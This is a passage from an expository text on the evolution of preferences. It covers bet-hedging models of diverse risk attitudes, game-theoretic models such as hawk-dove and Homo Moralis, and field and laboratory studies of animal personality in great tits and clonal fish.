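Heller and Nehama asked whether agents with different, fixed preferences could achieve the same result. In their model, a very large population reproduces asexually. Each agent lives for one generation and chooses once between a safe option that gives $\mu$ offspring and a risky one that gives the same number of offspring, $y$, to everyone who takes it. The options can change from one generation to the next.

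If a share $\alpha$ of the population gambles, the average number of offspring in that generation is $\alpha y+(1-\alpha)\mu$. Because the risk is aggregate, the long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of that average. If outcome $y_i$ has probability $p_i$, the rate is

$$G(\alpha)=\prod_i\bigl(\alpha y_i+(1-\alpha)\mu\bigr)^{p_i}$$

When the alternative to the aggregate gamble on 4 or 0.25 offspring is a safe 1, the population's long-run growth factor is 1 per generation whether everyone plays safe or everyone gambles. Any population with one shared preference and a fixed rule for breaking ties must do one or the other. If half gamble, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so the long-run growth factor is $\sqrt{2.5\times0.625}=1.25$ per generation. After ten good and ten bad generations, the divided population is about 87 times its original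 size, while a uniform one has returned to its original size. Members of the divided population average 37.5% fewer offspring than a population of gamblers in good generations, but 2.5 times as many in bad ones.

To find the best share, differentiate the logarithm of the growth rate:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln G(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y-\mu}{\alpha y+(1-\alpha)\mu}\right]$$

This slope falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so there is only one best share. For a gamble with a high outcome $h$ and a low outcome $l$ on either side of $\mu$, setting the slope to zero gives

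$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mu\,(\mathbb{E}[y]-\mu)}{(h-\mu)(\mu-l)}$$

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is $1.125/(3\times0.75)$, or one half. For a safe 2 offspring against a gamble on 1 or 5, another of Heller and Nehama's examples, it is two thirds. Cohen's problem is a special case: put the dormant seed's survival in place of $\mu$ and zero in place of $l$, and the formula becomes the one for germination.

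The slope at the two extremes determines when everyone in a population should make the same choice. At $\alpha=0$ it is $\mathbb{E}[y]/\mu-1$, so nobody should gamble if the safe amount is at least the gamble's arithmetic mean. At $\alpha=1$ it is $1-\mu\,\mathbb{E}[1/y]$, so everyone should gamble if the safe amount is at most the harmonic mean, $1/\mathbb{E}[1/y]$. If the safe amount is between these two means, only some should gamble. This is Heller and Nehama's first theorem. Brennan and Lo had already found the same two thresholds for identical agents who randomise.

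### From shares to preferences

An agent gambles when its certainty equivalent for the gamble is higher than the safe amount, $\mu$. The share of agents whose certainty equivalent exceeds $\mu$ must therefore equal the growth-maximising share, $\alpha^*$, at every $\mu$. Heller and Nehama's second theorem states that a distribution of preferences maximises growth if and only if this holds for every gamble. Certainty equivalents must then range from the gamble's harmonic mean to its arithmetic mean. If the agents keep the same order of caution across all gambles, the least cautious is risk neutral, with a CRRA coefficient of 0, and the most cautious has harmonic utility, with a coefficient of 2.

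For the gamble on 4 or 0.25, the formula gives the shares below. The third column shows who would gamble if everyone had CRRA utility, with coefficients spread evenly from 0 to 2.

| Safe offspring | Best share of gamblers | Share with even spread of coefficients | Growth if all are logarithmic | Growth at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 94% | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 65% | 1.000 | 1.103 |
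| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 28% | 1.500 | 1.591 |
| 2 | 7% | 6% | 2.000 | 2.004 |

Diversity helps most when the safe amount is close to the gamble's geometric mean, where a logarithmic agent is nearly indifferent between the two, and adds almost nothing when one option is clearly better. The even spread of coefficients produces shares close to the best ones, and because growth changes little near its peak, small errors in the share reduce it only slightly.

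In the exact optimum, only the agents at the two extremes maximise expected utility. Heller and Nehama show this with the median agent, who prefers a sure 3 offspring to a gamble that yields 20 offspring with probability 1/4 and 1.5 otherwise. If each option is replaced by a coin toss between that option and a further gamble on 10 or 15, the median agent prefers the coin toss that includes the risky option. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because mixing both options with the same third gamble should not change their order. According to the theorem, then, the optimal population has a spread of certainty equivalents that ordinary utility functions can only approximate.

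### How much growth a spread adds

Heller and Nehama measured how accurate the approximation is in a simulation of 10.7 million choices. For each choice they drew three random numbers between 0 and 1: the probability of the high outcome, the ratio of the low outcome to the safe amount, and the ratio of the safe amount to the high outcome. They compared 15 populations with the theoretical optimum.

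| Population | Growth per generation | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical optimum | 1.4251 | none |
| CRRA, coefficients uniform from 0 to 2 | 1.4232 | 0.14% |
| CRRA, coefficients bunched near 0 and 2 | 1.4211 | 0.29% |
| CRRA, coefficients mostly below 1 | 1.4118 | 0.93% |
| All logarithmic | 1.3949 | 2.1% |
| All harmonic | 1.3172 | 7.6% |
| All risk neutral | 1.3152 | 7.7% |

The population with uniformly spread coefficients grows about 2% more per generation than the all-logarithmic population, which makes it about seven times larger after 100 generations. Centring the coefficients on 1 matters more than the shape of their distribution, since a population bunched near the extremes loses less growth than one that leans to one side. The model therefore predicts the range and centre of the coefficients fairly precisely, but is consistent with many different distributions within that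 range. Heller and Nehama found the same broad pattern when they drew the gambles in other ways.

They conjecture that selection would stop at simple CRRA utilities, because the exact optimum requires more complicated preferences, and the disadvantage of needing more brainpower would outweigh the remaining 0.14% gain. They don't model that disadvantage, and without it even a gain of 0.14% per generation would add up to about 14% over 100 generations.

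The simulated gambles are also large. In a mid-range draw, the risky option yields either half or twice the safe amount. If a shared gamble instead yields 1.1 or 1/1.1 offspring against a safe 1, a population split evenly between the two options grows only about 0.1% faster per generation than one in which everyone chooses the same option. Selection strongly favours diversity only when reproduction varies widely and the whole population is affected at once.

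Heller and Nehama suggest that people carry their evolved attitudes to risk over from offspring to money, and note that about 80% of people in one life-insurance study had risk-aversion coefficients between 0 and 2. They expect the range to move upwards if extra consumption adds fewer and fewer offspring, but it can narrow instead. If the number of offspring is proportional to the square root of consumption, coefficients of 0 and 2 for offspring become 0.5 and 1.5 for consumption. People's choices about goods would then show less diversity than the model gives them over offspring.

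### Identical agents can make the same gain

The growth formula depends only on the share of agents that gamble. If every agent in a large population tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe 1 and the gamble on 4 or 0.25, half of them gamble and the population grows by a factor of 1.25. A population in which half the agents always gamble and half never do grows at the same rate. This is the most serious objection to inferring different utility functions from shared risk.

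Heller and Nehama reply that such an agent is complicated. It strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to either option, whereas an expected-utility agent never values a mixture above the better of its parts. In a diverse population, nobody has to randomise, and simple utility functions come close to the same result. But Heller and Nehama also describe an easier way for identical agents to randomise. Each could carry the whole distribution of preferences and draw one at random for every decision, as in a random utility model. The population would then have no preference heterogeneity. Their theorems give no reason to expect agents with different fixed preferences rather than identical agents that draw theirs at random.

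The model assumes that each agent makes one choice in its lifetime. If agents make more than one, fixed differences between them can do worse than having every agent choose at random. Suppose they face the gamble on 4 or 0.25 twice, with a separate shared outcome each time, and that an agent's number of offspring is the product of its two results. If half the agents always gamble and half never do, the population grows by a factor of about 1.46 per generation. If every agent tosses a coin each time to decide whether to gamble, it grows by a factor of 1.56. The fixed population hedges less well because none of its agents takes one gamble and refuses the other. If the results add instead of multiplying, the two populations do equally well.

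Identical agents could also reach the right split if each tried to maximise its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by its generation's average. Heller and Nehama credit this result to McNamara (1995), in *Implicit Frequency Dependence and Kin Selection in Fluctuating Environments*. When half the population gambles on 4 or 0.25, the average is 2.5 offspring in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones. A gambler has 1.6 times the average in good generations and 0.4 times in bad ones, while an agent that plays safe has the reverse. Both expect a relative fitness of 1, so neither gains by switching. If only 30% gambled, a gambler could expect 1.21 and a safe agent 0.91, so more would want to gamble.

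Agents of this kind all have the same utility function, which depends on other agents' offspring as well as their own. Heller and Nehama object that such agents would need to know what the rest of the population was doing, which was arguably implausible for most of our evolutionary past. This is a good objection to agents who calculate their relative fitness, but not to agents who randomise, since they can do so without knowing what others have chosen.

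An agent that plays safe gives up no relative fitness, measured against the rest of its generation, even though in the example it accepts 1 offspring when it could expect 2.125. This removes the apparent sacrifice in coin-flipping, which, according to Brennan and Lo, Cooper and Kaplan saw as a kind of altruism because the agent gives up expected offspring for the good of the population. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, stresses that the geometric mean principle describes what a population maximises, which need not be what any individual maximises.

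### One genotype, many temperaments

Heller and Nehama's population is monomorphic, meaning that every agent has the same genotype, which produces different degrees of risk aversion in different individuals. A polymorphic population, in which several heritable types persist together, would not have the same effect.

If gamblers and safe players were separate types, each had offspring only of its own type, and they began in equal numbers, gamblers would make up 80% of the population after one good generation and 20% after one bad one. Nothing would pull the shares back towards half, and after ten generations there would be about a 75% chance that one type outnumbered the other by at least 16 to 1. Each type would have a long-run growth rate of 1, so a genotype that produced both types would soon overtake them. Mutation could keep resupplying a rare type, and *Variety Is the Spice of Life*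 (Brennan, Lo and Zhang, 2018) gives it an important role in explaining why apparently irrational behaviour persists in changeable environments.

If chance in development sets each agent's risk aversion independently, the children of cautious parents will be no more cautious than anyone else, and identical twins will differ as much as strangers do. Heritable differences in risk aversion would therefore need another explanation. The model is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's argument that recombination keeps complex machinery uniform, since agents with the same genotype would all inherit the same machinery, including whatever randomizes their risk aversion, and still have different utility functions.

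According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, observers can seldom tell whether varied individuals come from one randomising genotype or from several genotypes. To establish bet-hedging, an investigator has to show not only that individuals vary, but also that the variation reduces both the average and the variability of the genotype's fitness. Researchers often skip this check, according to *Bet-hedging across generations*.

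### More than one risk, and risks that agents only partly share

Heller and Nehama allow only one risky option per generation. They note that if there are several independent ones with the same odds, the population should spread itself equally over them, and they treat the result as a single combined gamble. Differences in risk aversion can't produce that spread. Suppose agents choose between two feeding grounds that each yield 4 or 0.25 offspring, depending on their own independent weather. Every agent values the two equally, however cautious it is. A population that divides evenly between them grows by a factor of about 1.46 per generation, but it will divide only if agents choose at random or prefer different feeding grounds.

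A spread of risk attitudes might not protect the nesting animals, because the valley offers the same payoff as the plateau at better odds. No agent that judges by its own offspring would prefer the plateau, whether its CRRA coefficient was 0 or 2, so a population with every risk attitude in that range could crowd into the valley and drown together. Diverse risk attitudes protect a population when one option is safer than the other. In other cases, the population needs a different kind of diversity.

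The model also measures success only by long-run growth, and assumes a population too large to die out by chance. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* disputes that measure for populations that can go extinct. A small population can die out before it benefits from a higher growth rate, so the spread of attitudes that maximises growth may not best protect it from extinction.

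Finally, Heller and Nehama's gamble has the same outcome for everyone who takes it, apart from private luck that averages out. Most real risks are partly shared and partly private, and the private part affects growth only through its average, as in Robson's criterion. Suppose a common coin decides half of the gamblers' results and each gambler's private coin decides the rest. Gamblers now average about 3.06 offspring in good generations and 1.19 in bad ones. The harmonic mean of these figures is 1.71, which is more than the safe option's 1, so the population grows fastest if everyone gambles. It would grow by a factor of 1.91 per generation, against 1.49 with an even split. With a safe option of 1, a mixed population would grow fastest only if the common coin decided more than about 82% of the results.

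Agents with coefficients anywhere from 0 to 2 would all choose correctly here, provided they averaged over private luck first. Their utility functions would still differ, but selection couldn't maintain the difference because it wouldn't affect the choice. The case for diverse utilities therefore depends on how often large, widely shared risks came up. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, find that different patterns of reproductive risk lead to different utility functions. If selection had long acted separately on two fishing peoples, one losing whole fleets to single storms and the other losing boats one at a time, it would have favoured a mixture of bold and cautious members much more strongly in the first.

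## When strategic interaction keeps several kinds of preference in a population

Robson and Samuelson's argument for a single best utility function requires that a type's fitness not depend on how common the type is. That condition fails when individuals fight, bargain or cooperate, because each one's success then depends on what the others do, and so on how common each type is. Biologists call this frequency dependence. If a type does better the rarer it is, it spreads when rare and declines when common, so two heritable types can persist at steady shares, which bet-hedging could not maintain.

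### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 4 units of fitness. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove 0. Two doves share the food and get 2 each. Two hawks fight until one wins the 4 and the other suffers an injury that costs 6, so each averages −1. If a share $h$ of opponents play hawk, the average payoffs are

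$$W_{\text{hawk}}=4-5h,\qquad W_{\text{dove}}=2-2h$$

When half the opponents play hawk, a hawk averages 1.5 and a dove 1, so hawks spread. When 80% do, a hawk averages 0 and a dove 0.4, so hawks decline. When two-thirds do, hawks and doves both average 0.67.

The game determines this mix of actions but not who takes them. The mix is the same if two-thirds of the animals always play hawk and the rest always play dove, if every animal plays hawk two-thirds of the time, or if half always play hawk and the other half do so a third of the time. Selection hardly favours any of these populations over the others. If a few animals that always play hawk join a population of randomisers, hawks become slightly too common and the newcomers do slightly worse than everyone else. But if two animals that always play hawk arrive for every one that always plays dove, the mix stays the same and no animal gains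 or loses.

Even lasting differences in behaviour need not reflect different utility functions here. An animal whose utility equals its fitness is indifferent between the two actions when two-thirds of its opponents play hawk, so it might always fight out of habit. To tell whether it fights out of habit or because it likes fighting, an investigator would have to move it away from this equilibrium. Against an opponent that was certain to fight, it would back down if its utility were its fitness, but not if it liked fighting.

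### Selection acting on preferences

Güth and Yaari (1992) developed a way to model the evolution of preferences rather than actions, which economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. It has four steps:

1. Each agent inherits preferences, which may differ from its fitness.
2. Agents meet, and each may or may not know what the other wants.
3. They reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each does what is best by its own preferences given what the others do.
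4. Their actions produce material payoffs, measured in fitness, and types with higher average payoffs become more common.

Preferences change only over generations, so the agents have time to settle into an equilibrium before the mix of types shifts. An agent whose utility equals its material payoff is called a materialist. Whether materialists outcompete other types depends largely on the second step, even though only they try to maximise what selection rewards.

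### When agents can see each other's preferences

Suppose a population of materialists plays the hawk-dove game, and a few fighters appear who prefer to play hawk whatever the opponent does. If everyone can recognise a fighter, a materialist who meets one plays dove, because against hawk, dove earns 0 and hawk earns −1. The fighter gets 4. Two materialists average only 0.67 each when they meet, so fighters spread at first. Their advantage shrinks as they become more common, because two fighters who meet get −1 each. At a fighter share of $x$, fighters average $4-5x$ and materialists $0.67(1-x)$. The two averages are equal at about 77% fighters. If either type becomes rarer than it is in this mix, it earns more than the other type.

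This population has two utility functions, and selection maintains both. The fighters' taste for fighting hurts them directly, because they fight when they would do better to retreat, but helps them indirectly, because it makes others retreat. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes the same two effects for social preferences. Concern for others directly hurts the agent that has it but can lead an opponent to share more.

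The mix lasts only if no other preferences can arise. Everyone in it averages 0.15, far less than the 2 they would get if they all played dove. Suppose a new type treats fighters and materialists as a materialist would, but plays dove whenever it recognises one of its own. It does as well as materialists against everyone else and better with its own kind, so it spreads. Robson described such mutants in 1990, and they are now known as "secret handshake" mutants.

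Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference to arise, and found that only efficient outcomes can survive when everyone can see everyone else's preferences. In the hawk-dove game, that means everyone plays dove. This happens, for example, in a population of agents who play dove only when certain that the opponent will too, and otherwise play hawk. A fighter that enters this population gets −1 from nearly every encounter. Other preferences could support the same behaviour, so the result doesn't predict a single utility function, only how agents will act. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) reports that Samuelson had criticised earlier models for allowing only a few preferences and for assuming that everyone could see them. The mixture of fighters and materialists depends on both assumptions.

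### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can recognise a fighter, materialists can respond only to how often opponents play hawk overall. Suppose 40% of the population are fighters. The materialists then play hawk about 44% of the time, which keeps the overall share of hawk play at two-thirds, and everyone earns an average payoff of 0.67. The same adjustment works for any share of fighters up to two-thirds. Above that, materialists all play dove and do better than the fighters.

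Ely and Yilankaya (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, behaviour can last only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that materialist preferences are then stable in a wide range of settings, as long as groups with the same preferences are small enough that agents remain unsure whom they will meet. Other preferences that lead to the same behaviour can persist alongside self-interest. Economists often summarise these results by saying that evolution favours self-interest when preferences are hidden, which is therefore right only about behaviour.

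How many kinds of preference persist depends on the range of games the agents play. Suppose the animals also meet over scraps worth 1, with the same loss from injury. If 40% are fighters, they average −0.4 in these contests, while materialists play dove and average 0.3. Fighters decline until they are no more than a sixth of the population, when materialists can again offset them. *Smart Transformations* (2015) examines which ways of valuing outcomes succeed across a whole class of games, whereas most earlier work studied one game at a time. Results for a single game probably overstate how much variety persists under selection, since two utility functions that lead to the same choices in one game will often lead to different choices in another.

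How a model defines success also matters. Showing that no rare mutant can displace a population doesn't show where the population will end up or how many types it will contain. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* instead follows the whole distribution of preferences over time and characterises the types that remain in the limit.

### When agents sometimes recognise each other

Most social animals, including humans, know something about one another's temperaments, so the realistic cases lie between full visibility and none. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, each agent sees the opponent's preferences with probability $p$, independently of whether the opponent sees the agent's. A prisoner's dilemma shows how much even a small $p$ can matter. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

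| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 3 |

Suppose everyone defects, and mutants appear who cooperate only when they recognise another mutant. With everyone else they get 3, as before. When two of them meet, each averages

$$4p^2+(1+5)\,p(1-p)+3(1-p)^2=3+p^2$$

The mutants' average payoff is more than 3 for any positive $p$, so mutual defection is unstable even if recognition is rare. But if the payoff for cooperating with a defector were 0 instead of 1, the average would be $3-p+2p^2$, and the mutants would gain only if they recognised each other more than half the time.

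Agents in this model may rarely recognize an opponent's preferences, but they are never mistaken when they do. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the model's result depends on this accuracy. If agents instead receive a signal with almost no information about the opponent's preferences, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any change of action makes an agent worse off) is stable again, however often the signal arrives. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutants who can barely tell their own kind from others will often cooperate with defectors by mistake, and while the mutants are rare, nearly everyone they meet is a defector.

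Mimics are another threat, because an agent that looks like a cooperator but defects gets the benefits of the reputation without cooperating. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) therefore treats the abilities to detect and fake preferences as traits that evolve together with the preferences. This is more plausible than assuming that preferences have a fixed level of visibility, because when a reputation for cooperating is valuable, agents also benefit from faking it.

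### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

People mix mostly with relatives, neighbours and others who share their upbringing, so a rare type may meet its own kind more often than it would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied hidden preferences under this kind of assortative matching. The utility function that they found to be stable is

$$u(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

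Here $x$ is the agent's strategy, $y$ is the other player's, and $\pi$ is the material payoff. The first term represents self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if both players used its strategy, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. The weight $\kappa$, which they call the degree of morality, ranges from 0 for a materialist to 1 for an agent that considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

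If everyone in the hawk-dove game has the same $\kappa$, they play hawk with probability $2(1-\kappa)/3(1+\kappa)$.

| Degree of morality | Probability of playing hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0% | 2.00 |

The stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, $\sigma$. This index is the amount by which a mutant's chance of meeting another mutant exceeds a resident's chance of meeting one, when mutants are very rare. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. It is one half for full siblings who each copy the preferences of a randomly chosen parent, because a rare mutant's sibling copies the same parent half the time.

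The reason for the match between $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ is simple. A rare mutant that plays $x$ meets another mutant with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise, so its average fitness is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y)+\sigma\,\pi(x,x)$$

This is the same as the utility function with $\kappa=\sigma$. Residents who maximise it are already playing the best strategy available to any mutant. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$. In a population of materialists, whose average payoff is 0.67, a rare mutant that always plays dove gets 0.67 from materialists and 2 from its own kind, so it averages 1 and spreads. In a population with $\kappa=0.25$, the same mutant averages 1.4 against the residents' 1.52, so it disappears.

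Assortative matching also means that specialists and randomisers no longer do equally well. With $\sigma=0.25$, a population of specialised hawks and doves settles at one-third hawks, and everyone earns an average payoff of 1.5. A rare mutant that tosses a fair coin to choose its action averages about 1.69, because two coin-tossers fight less often than two hawks. Selection here favours agents that all randomise in the same way. An agent with $\kappa=0.25$ strictly prefers a 40% chance of playing hawk to either action. Alger and Weibull (2012) note in the working-paper version that such preferences generally violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

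Their theorem leaves room for other types. It requires the stable type to have a single best reply to its own strategy, and it shows that type to be stable only against mutants that would behave differently. An agent that likes to play hawk 40% of the time would do as well as the residents of a population with $\kappa=0.25$. If the set of possible preferences is wide enough, no type is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because some other type always behaves identically. If an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, as in choices between private gambles, every degree of morality $\kappa$ does equally well.

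Alger and Weibull's model therefore favours a common utility function if agents play the same game with the same degree of assortativity. Assortativity is very plausible, but a common degree of it is less plausible, because brothers who farm together and strangers who trade at a port have quite different chances of sharing inherited preferences. People might inherit a rule that makes them more moral with relatives than with strangers, or isolated communities might evolve different values of $\kappa$. The model supports either possibility, but only the second gives people different utility functions.

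### Choosing partners

In all these models, agents have to play whomever they meet, but in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) they can choose their partners. Two partners can agree on a plan, which may depend on a coin toss, as long as each wants to keep to it. A set of pairings is stable if no two agents would both prefer to leave their current partners for each other.

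Free choice of partners eliminates the mixture of fighters and materialists, even if everyone can see everyone's preferences. A materialist who gets 0 against a fighter can pair with another materialist instead, toss a coin to decide who plays hawk, and average 2. The fighters can then pair only with each other, and they average −1. The 77% share of fighters depended on materialists having no way to avoid them.

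Wang and Wu show, however, that partner choice can also keep two types in a population. Their example has red and blue agents playing the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. Each agent cares about its own payoff, and also about its partner's if the partner is the other type. When a red and a blue agent play, each wants to maximise their joint payoff, so they cooperate and get 4 each. Two agents of the same type would care only about their own payoffs, so they would defect and get 3 each.

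When red and blue agents are equally common, every red agent has a blue partner and everyone gets 4. If red agents increase to 60% of the population, a third of them have to pair with other red agents. Red agents then average 3.67 while blue agents still get 4, so selection moves the population back towards equal numbers. A small group of mutants with any other preferences cannot average more than 4, since no pair can get more than 8 in total.

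Both types follow the rule "care about partners who are unlike me", so their preferences differ only in the way that those of two copies of a selfish agent differ, where each copy wants resources for itself. The example also requires that nobody can fake a label, because a selfish agent that passed for blue could attract a cooperative red partner, defect and get a payoff of 5.

Other mixtures can last without any force restoring their proportions. Wang and Wu identify two kinds of agent that do at least as well as any rival when preferences are visible. One kind wants first to maximise the pair's joint payoff and then to get as much of it as possible for itself. The other cares about the pair's joint payoff only if its partner is of its own type. Either kind can secure half the highest joint payoff on average, and no population can average more than that. Selection therefore favours neither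 kind, and a population can contain both in any proportions. But chance could change their shares or eliminate one, because neither does better when it is rare.

When preferences are hidden, only the agents that care about their own type always keep their advantage. Agents of the first kind can get stuck with partners who take most of the joint payoff, since they can't be sure that someone new would treat them better. Agents that care about their own type get nothing they value from outsiders, so they lose nothing by leaving and keep looking until they find a partner of their own type. This assumes that agents can form new pairs whenever they like and that searching doesn't reduce their payoff. Those assumptions are more plausible for trading partners in a large town than for animals that meet a few neighbours in a lifetime.

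### Games between separate populations

Many interactions are between members of different groups, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang model them by drawing each player from a separate population, so that a mutant never meets its own kind. In one of their games, each player chooses C or D. Suppose each gets 10 if both choose C, 15 if their choices differ, and 0 if both choose D.

If a single population plays this game and everyone can see everyone else's preferences, the stable outcome is for each agent to choose C 75% of the time. Their average payoff is then 11.25, the most that identical agents can get by randomising independently. If two populations play each other instead, everyone can get 15, with all members of one population choosing C and all members of the other choosing D. This outcome is stable if, for example, members of the first population simply prefer C and members of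 the second prefer D.

Tu and Juang also analyse the conflict between the sexes over raising offspring, which Dawkins described in 1976. Males can be faithful or philandering, and females can be coy (insisting on a long courtship) or fast.

| Male and female payoffs | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful male | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering male | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

In Tu and Juang's example, a population of faithful males and fast females can be stable if preferences are visible, even though a materialist male would philander with a fast female and get 15 instead of 5. The males are faithful whenever the female might be coy, and are indifferent if she is certain to be fast. The females are willing to be fast only if the male is certain to be faithful, so they are coy with a male known to prefer philandering, and he gets 0. If preferences were hidden, females could not respond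 to such a male by being coy, and the population would no longer be stable.

We can infer little from these results about variety within each population. If preferences are visible and the outcome is stable, all members of a population get the same payoff in every match, whatever their preferences. Several utility functions may coexist, but none has an advantage when rare. With three or more populations, some games have no stable outcome, because mutants in different populations can help one another in ways that harm the residents.

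The assumption of separate populations suits two species, or buyers and sellers who learn only from their own side of the market. It suits males and females less well, because sons and daughters inherit genes from both parents, and a gene that changes preferences in one sex may change them in the other. Separate populations are unnecessary if identical agents can assign roles. In Wang and Wu's model, two partners playing the game with C and D could toss a coin to decide who chooses which, and both would get 15 with the same utility function.

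## Consistent differences between individual animals

Selection could favour one utility function or several, depending on the risks and games that a species has faced, so only observation can show which it has produced in real animals. Because animals can't report what they want, biologists test each one more than once to see whether it differs from others of its species in the same way each time. They call such lasting differences personality.

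### Repeatability

The standard measure of consistency is repeatability, the share of the variance in a behaviour that lies between individuals:

$$R=\frac{s_A^2}{s_A^2+s_W^2}$$

Here $s_A^2$ is the variance between individuals, and $s_W^2$ is the variance within each individual from one occasion to the next. Repeatability is 1 if every animal always behaves in its own fixed way, and 0 if all the animals behave the same on average.

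Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, collected 759 estimates of repeatability, the share of variation in a behaviour that is due to differences between individuals. The estimates came from 114 studies of 98 species, excluding domesticated and zoo animals, and averaged 0.37. At that average, if scores follow a normal distribution, the more aggressive of two animals in one test will also be the more aggressive in a second test about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Individual differences are real, but a single test measures them poorly. If an investigator averages four tests of each animal, individual differences account for about 70% of the variance in the averages.

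Some kinds of behaviour are much more repeatable than others. Aggression, mating and habitat choice were among the most repeatable, and activity, migration and mate preference were among the least. Mate preference is especially relevant to utility because the animal chooses between options, yet its repeatability averaged only about 0.28 in warm-blooded vertebrates and 0.18 in cold-blooded ones. A female who switches from one kind of male to another may still have a stable utility function. Bell and colleagues point out that her choice can change with her age and condition, and that the first test may teach her what males are available.

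High repeatability can also mislead, because it may reflect an animal's lasting circumstances. Bell and colleagues found that behaviour was more repeatable when tests were less than a year apart, once they set aside two unusually large studies. An animal's hunger, size and dominance are likely to be similar in two tests that close together. Repeatability was also higher in the field than in the laboratory, although conditions in the field presumably vary more. Perhaps wild animals live in persistently different places, so that a bird with a rich territory would behave differently from one with a poor territory in every test.

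Later estimates of repeatability are in the same range or lower. *Parasites influence the physiology and personality in a small mammal* reports about 0.33 for exploration, boldness and docility in 30 plateau pikas. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* found reliable individual differences in only five of ten behaviours, with repeatabilities from 0.14 to 0.42. Individual differences accounted for 14% of the variance in aggression, while social context accounted for 27%.

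### Great tits in good and bad winters

A repeatable difference does not necessarily affect survival or reproduction. Dingemanse (2003), in *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment*, measured repeatability, survival and reproduction in wild great tits in the Netherlands. He and his colleagues caught birds, released each one alone the next morning into a room with five artificial trees, and counted its flights and hops in the first two minutes. They tested 1,342 birds over four years and returned them to the wild. Among recaptured birds, the repeatability of this exploration score ranged from 0.27 to 0.48. Its heritability, estimated by comparing parents with offspring, was between 0.22 and 0.41. The score was unrelated to a bird's age, sex or bodily condition, so hunger or poor health is unlikely to explain it.

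*Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment* (Dingemanse, Both and colleagues, 2004) reports that the link between exploration speed and survival reversed from year to year. Slow-exploring males and fast-exploring females survived better in 1999 and 2001, while fast males and slow females survived better in 2000. Mothers' exploration scores also affected how many of their young survived to breed nearby. Mothers with middling scores tended to do best in 1999 and 2001, and those with very high or very low scores tended to do best in 2000.

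Beech trees produced a large crop of nuts in only one of the three winters studied, 2000–01. Dingemanse suggests that females, who give way to males at food, gain from being aggressive when food is scarce, and that aggression helps males keep their territories after a winter with plenty of food, when more birds survive to compete for them. This is plausible, but with only one such winter, anything else that was different about that year could have caused the reversal.

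Dingemanse argues that selection of this kind helps to preserve heritable variation. Reversals alone would not preserve it indefinitely because, as with separate lines of gamblers and safe players, nothing favours whichever type has become rare. The opposite effects on males and females may slow the loss, because a gene for fast exploring passes through both sexes. But Dingemanse found signs that birds with middling scores had the highest life expectancy, though they were never the best survivors of either sex in any year. If that holds over many years, selection should gradually narrow the range of scores.

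The field data show that selection can favour different behaviour in different years, but they provide much less information about utility. A bird that moves quickly between the trees may like novelty, expect less danger, or simply be faster. In the laboratory, fast explorers also approached strange objects sooner and started more fights, so the score reflects more than speed. The differences disappeared when birds repeated the same test, which suggests that they depend on the situation being unfamiliar. Birds could show this pattern equally well if they differed in their beliefs about unfamiliar places or in how much they liked them.

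### Genetically identical fish

Heritable differences can't be the whole explanation, because animals with the same genes also develop different personalities. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) used mothers that were sisters from one brood. They took 12 newborn fish from each litter and assigned four to each of three conditions. Some fish lived alone from birth, some spent 7 days in a group of four before living alone, and some spent 28 days in a group. Water temperature varied by no more than 1°C, and all the fish had as much food as they could eat.

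When the fish were seven weeks old, Bierbach and colleagues placed each one in an open tank four times, two days apart, and recorded how far it swam in five minutes. Of the 96 fish, 94 survived to be tested. Differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variance in distance, even among fish that had never met another fish. Early contact with other fish had no detectable effect, although with 31 or 32 fish in each condition the experiment could have missed a modest one.

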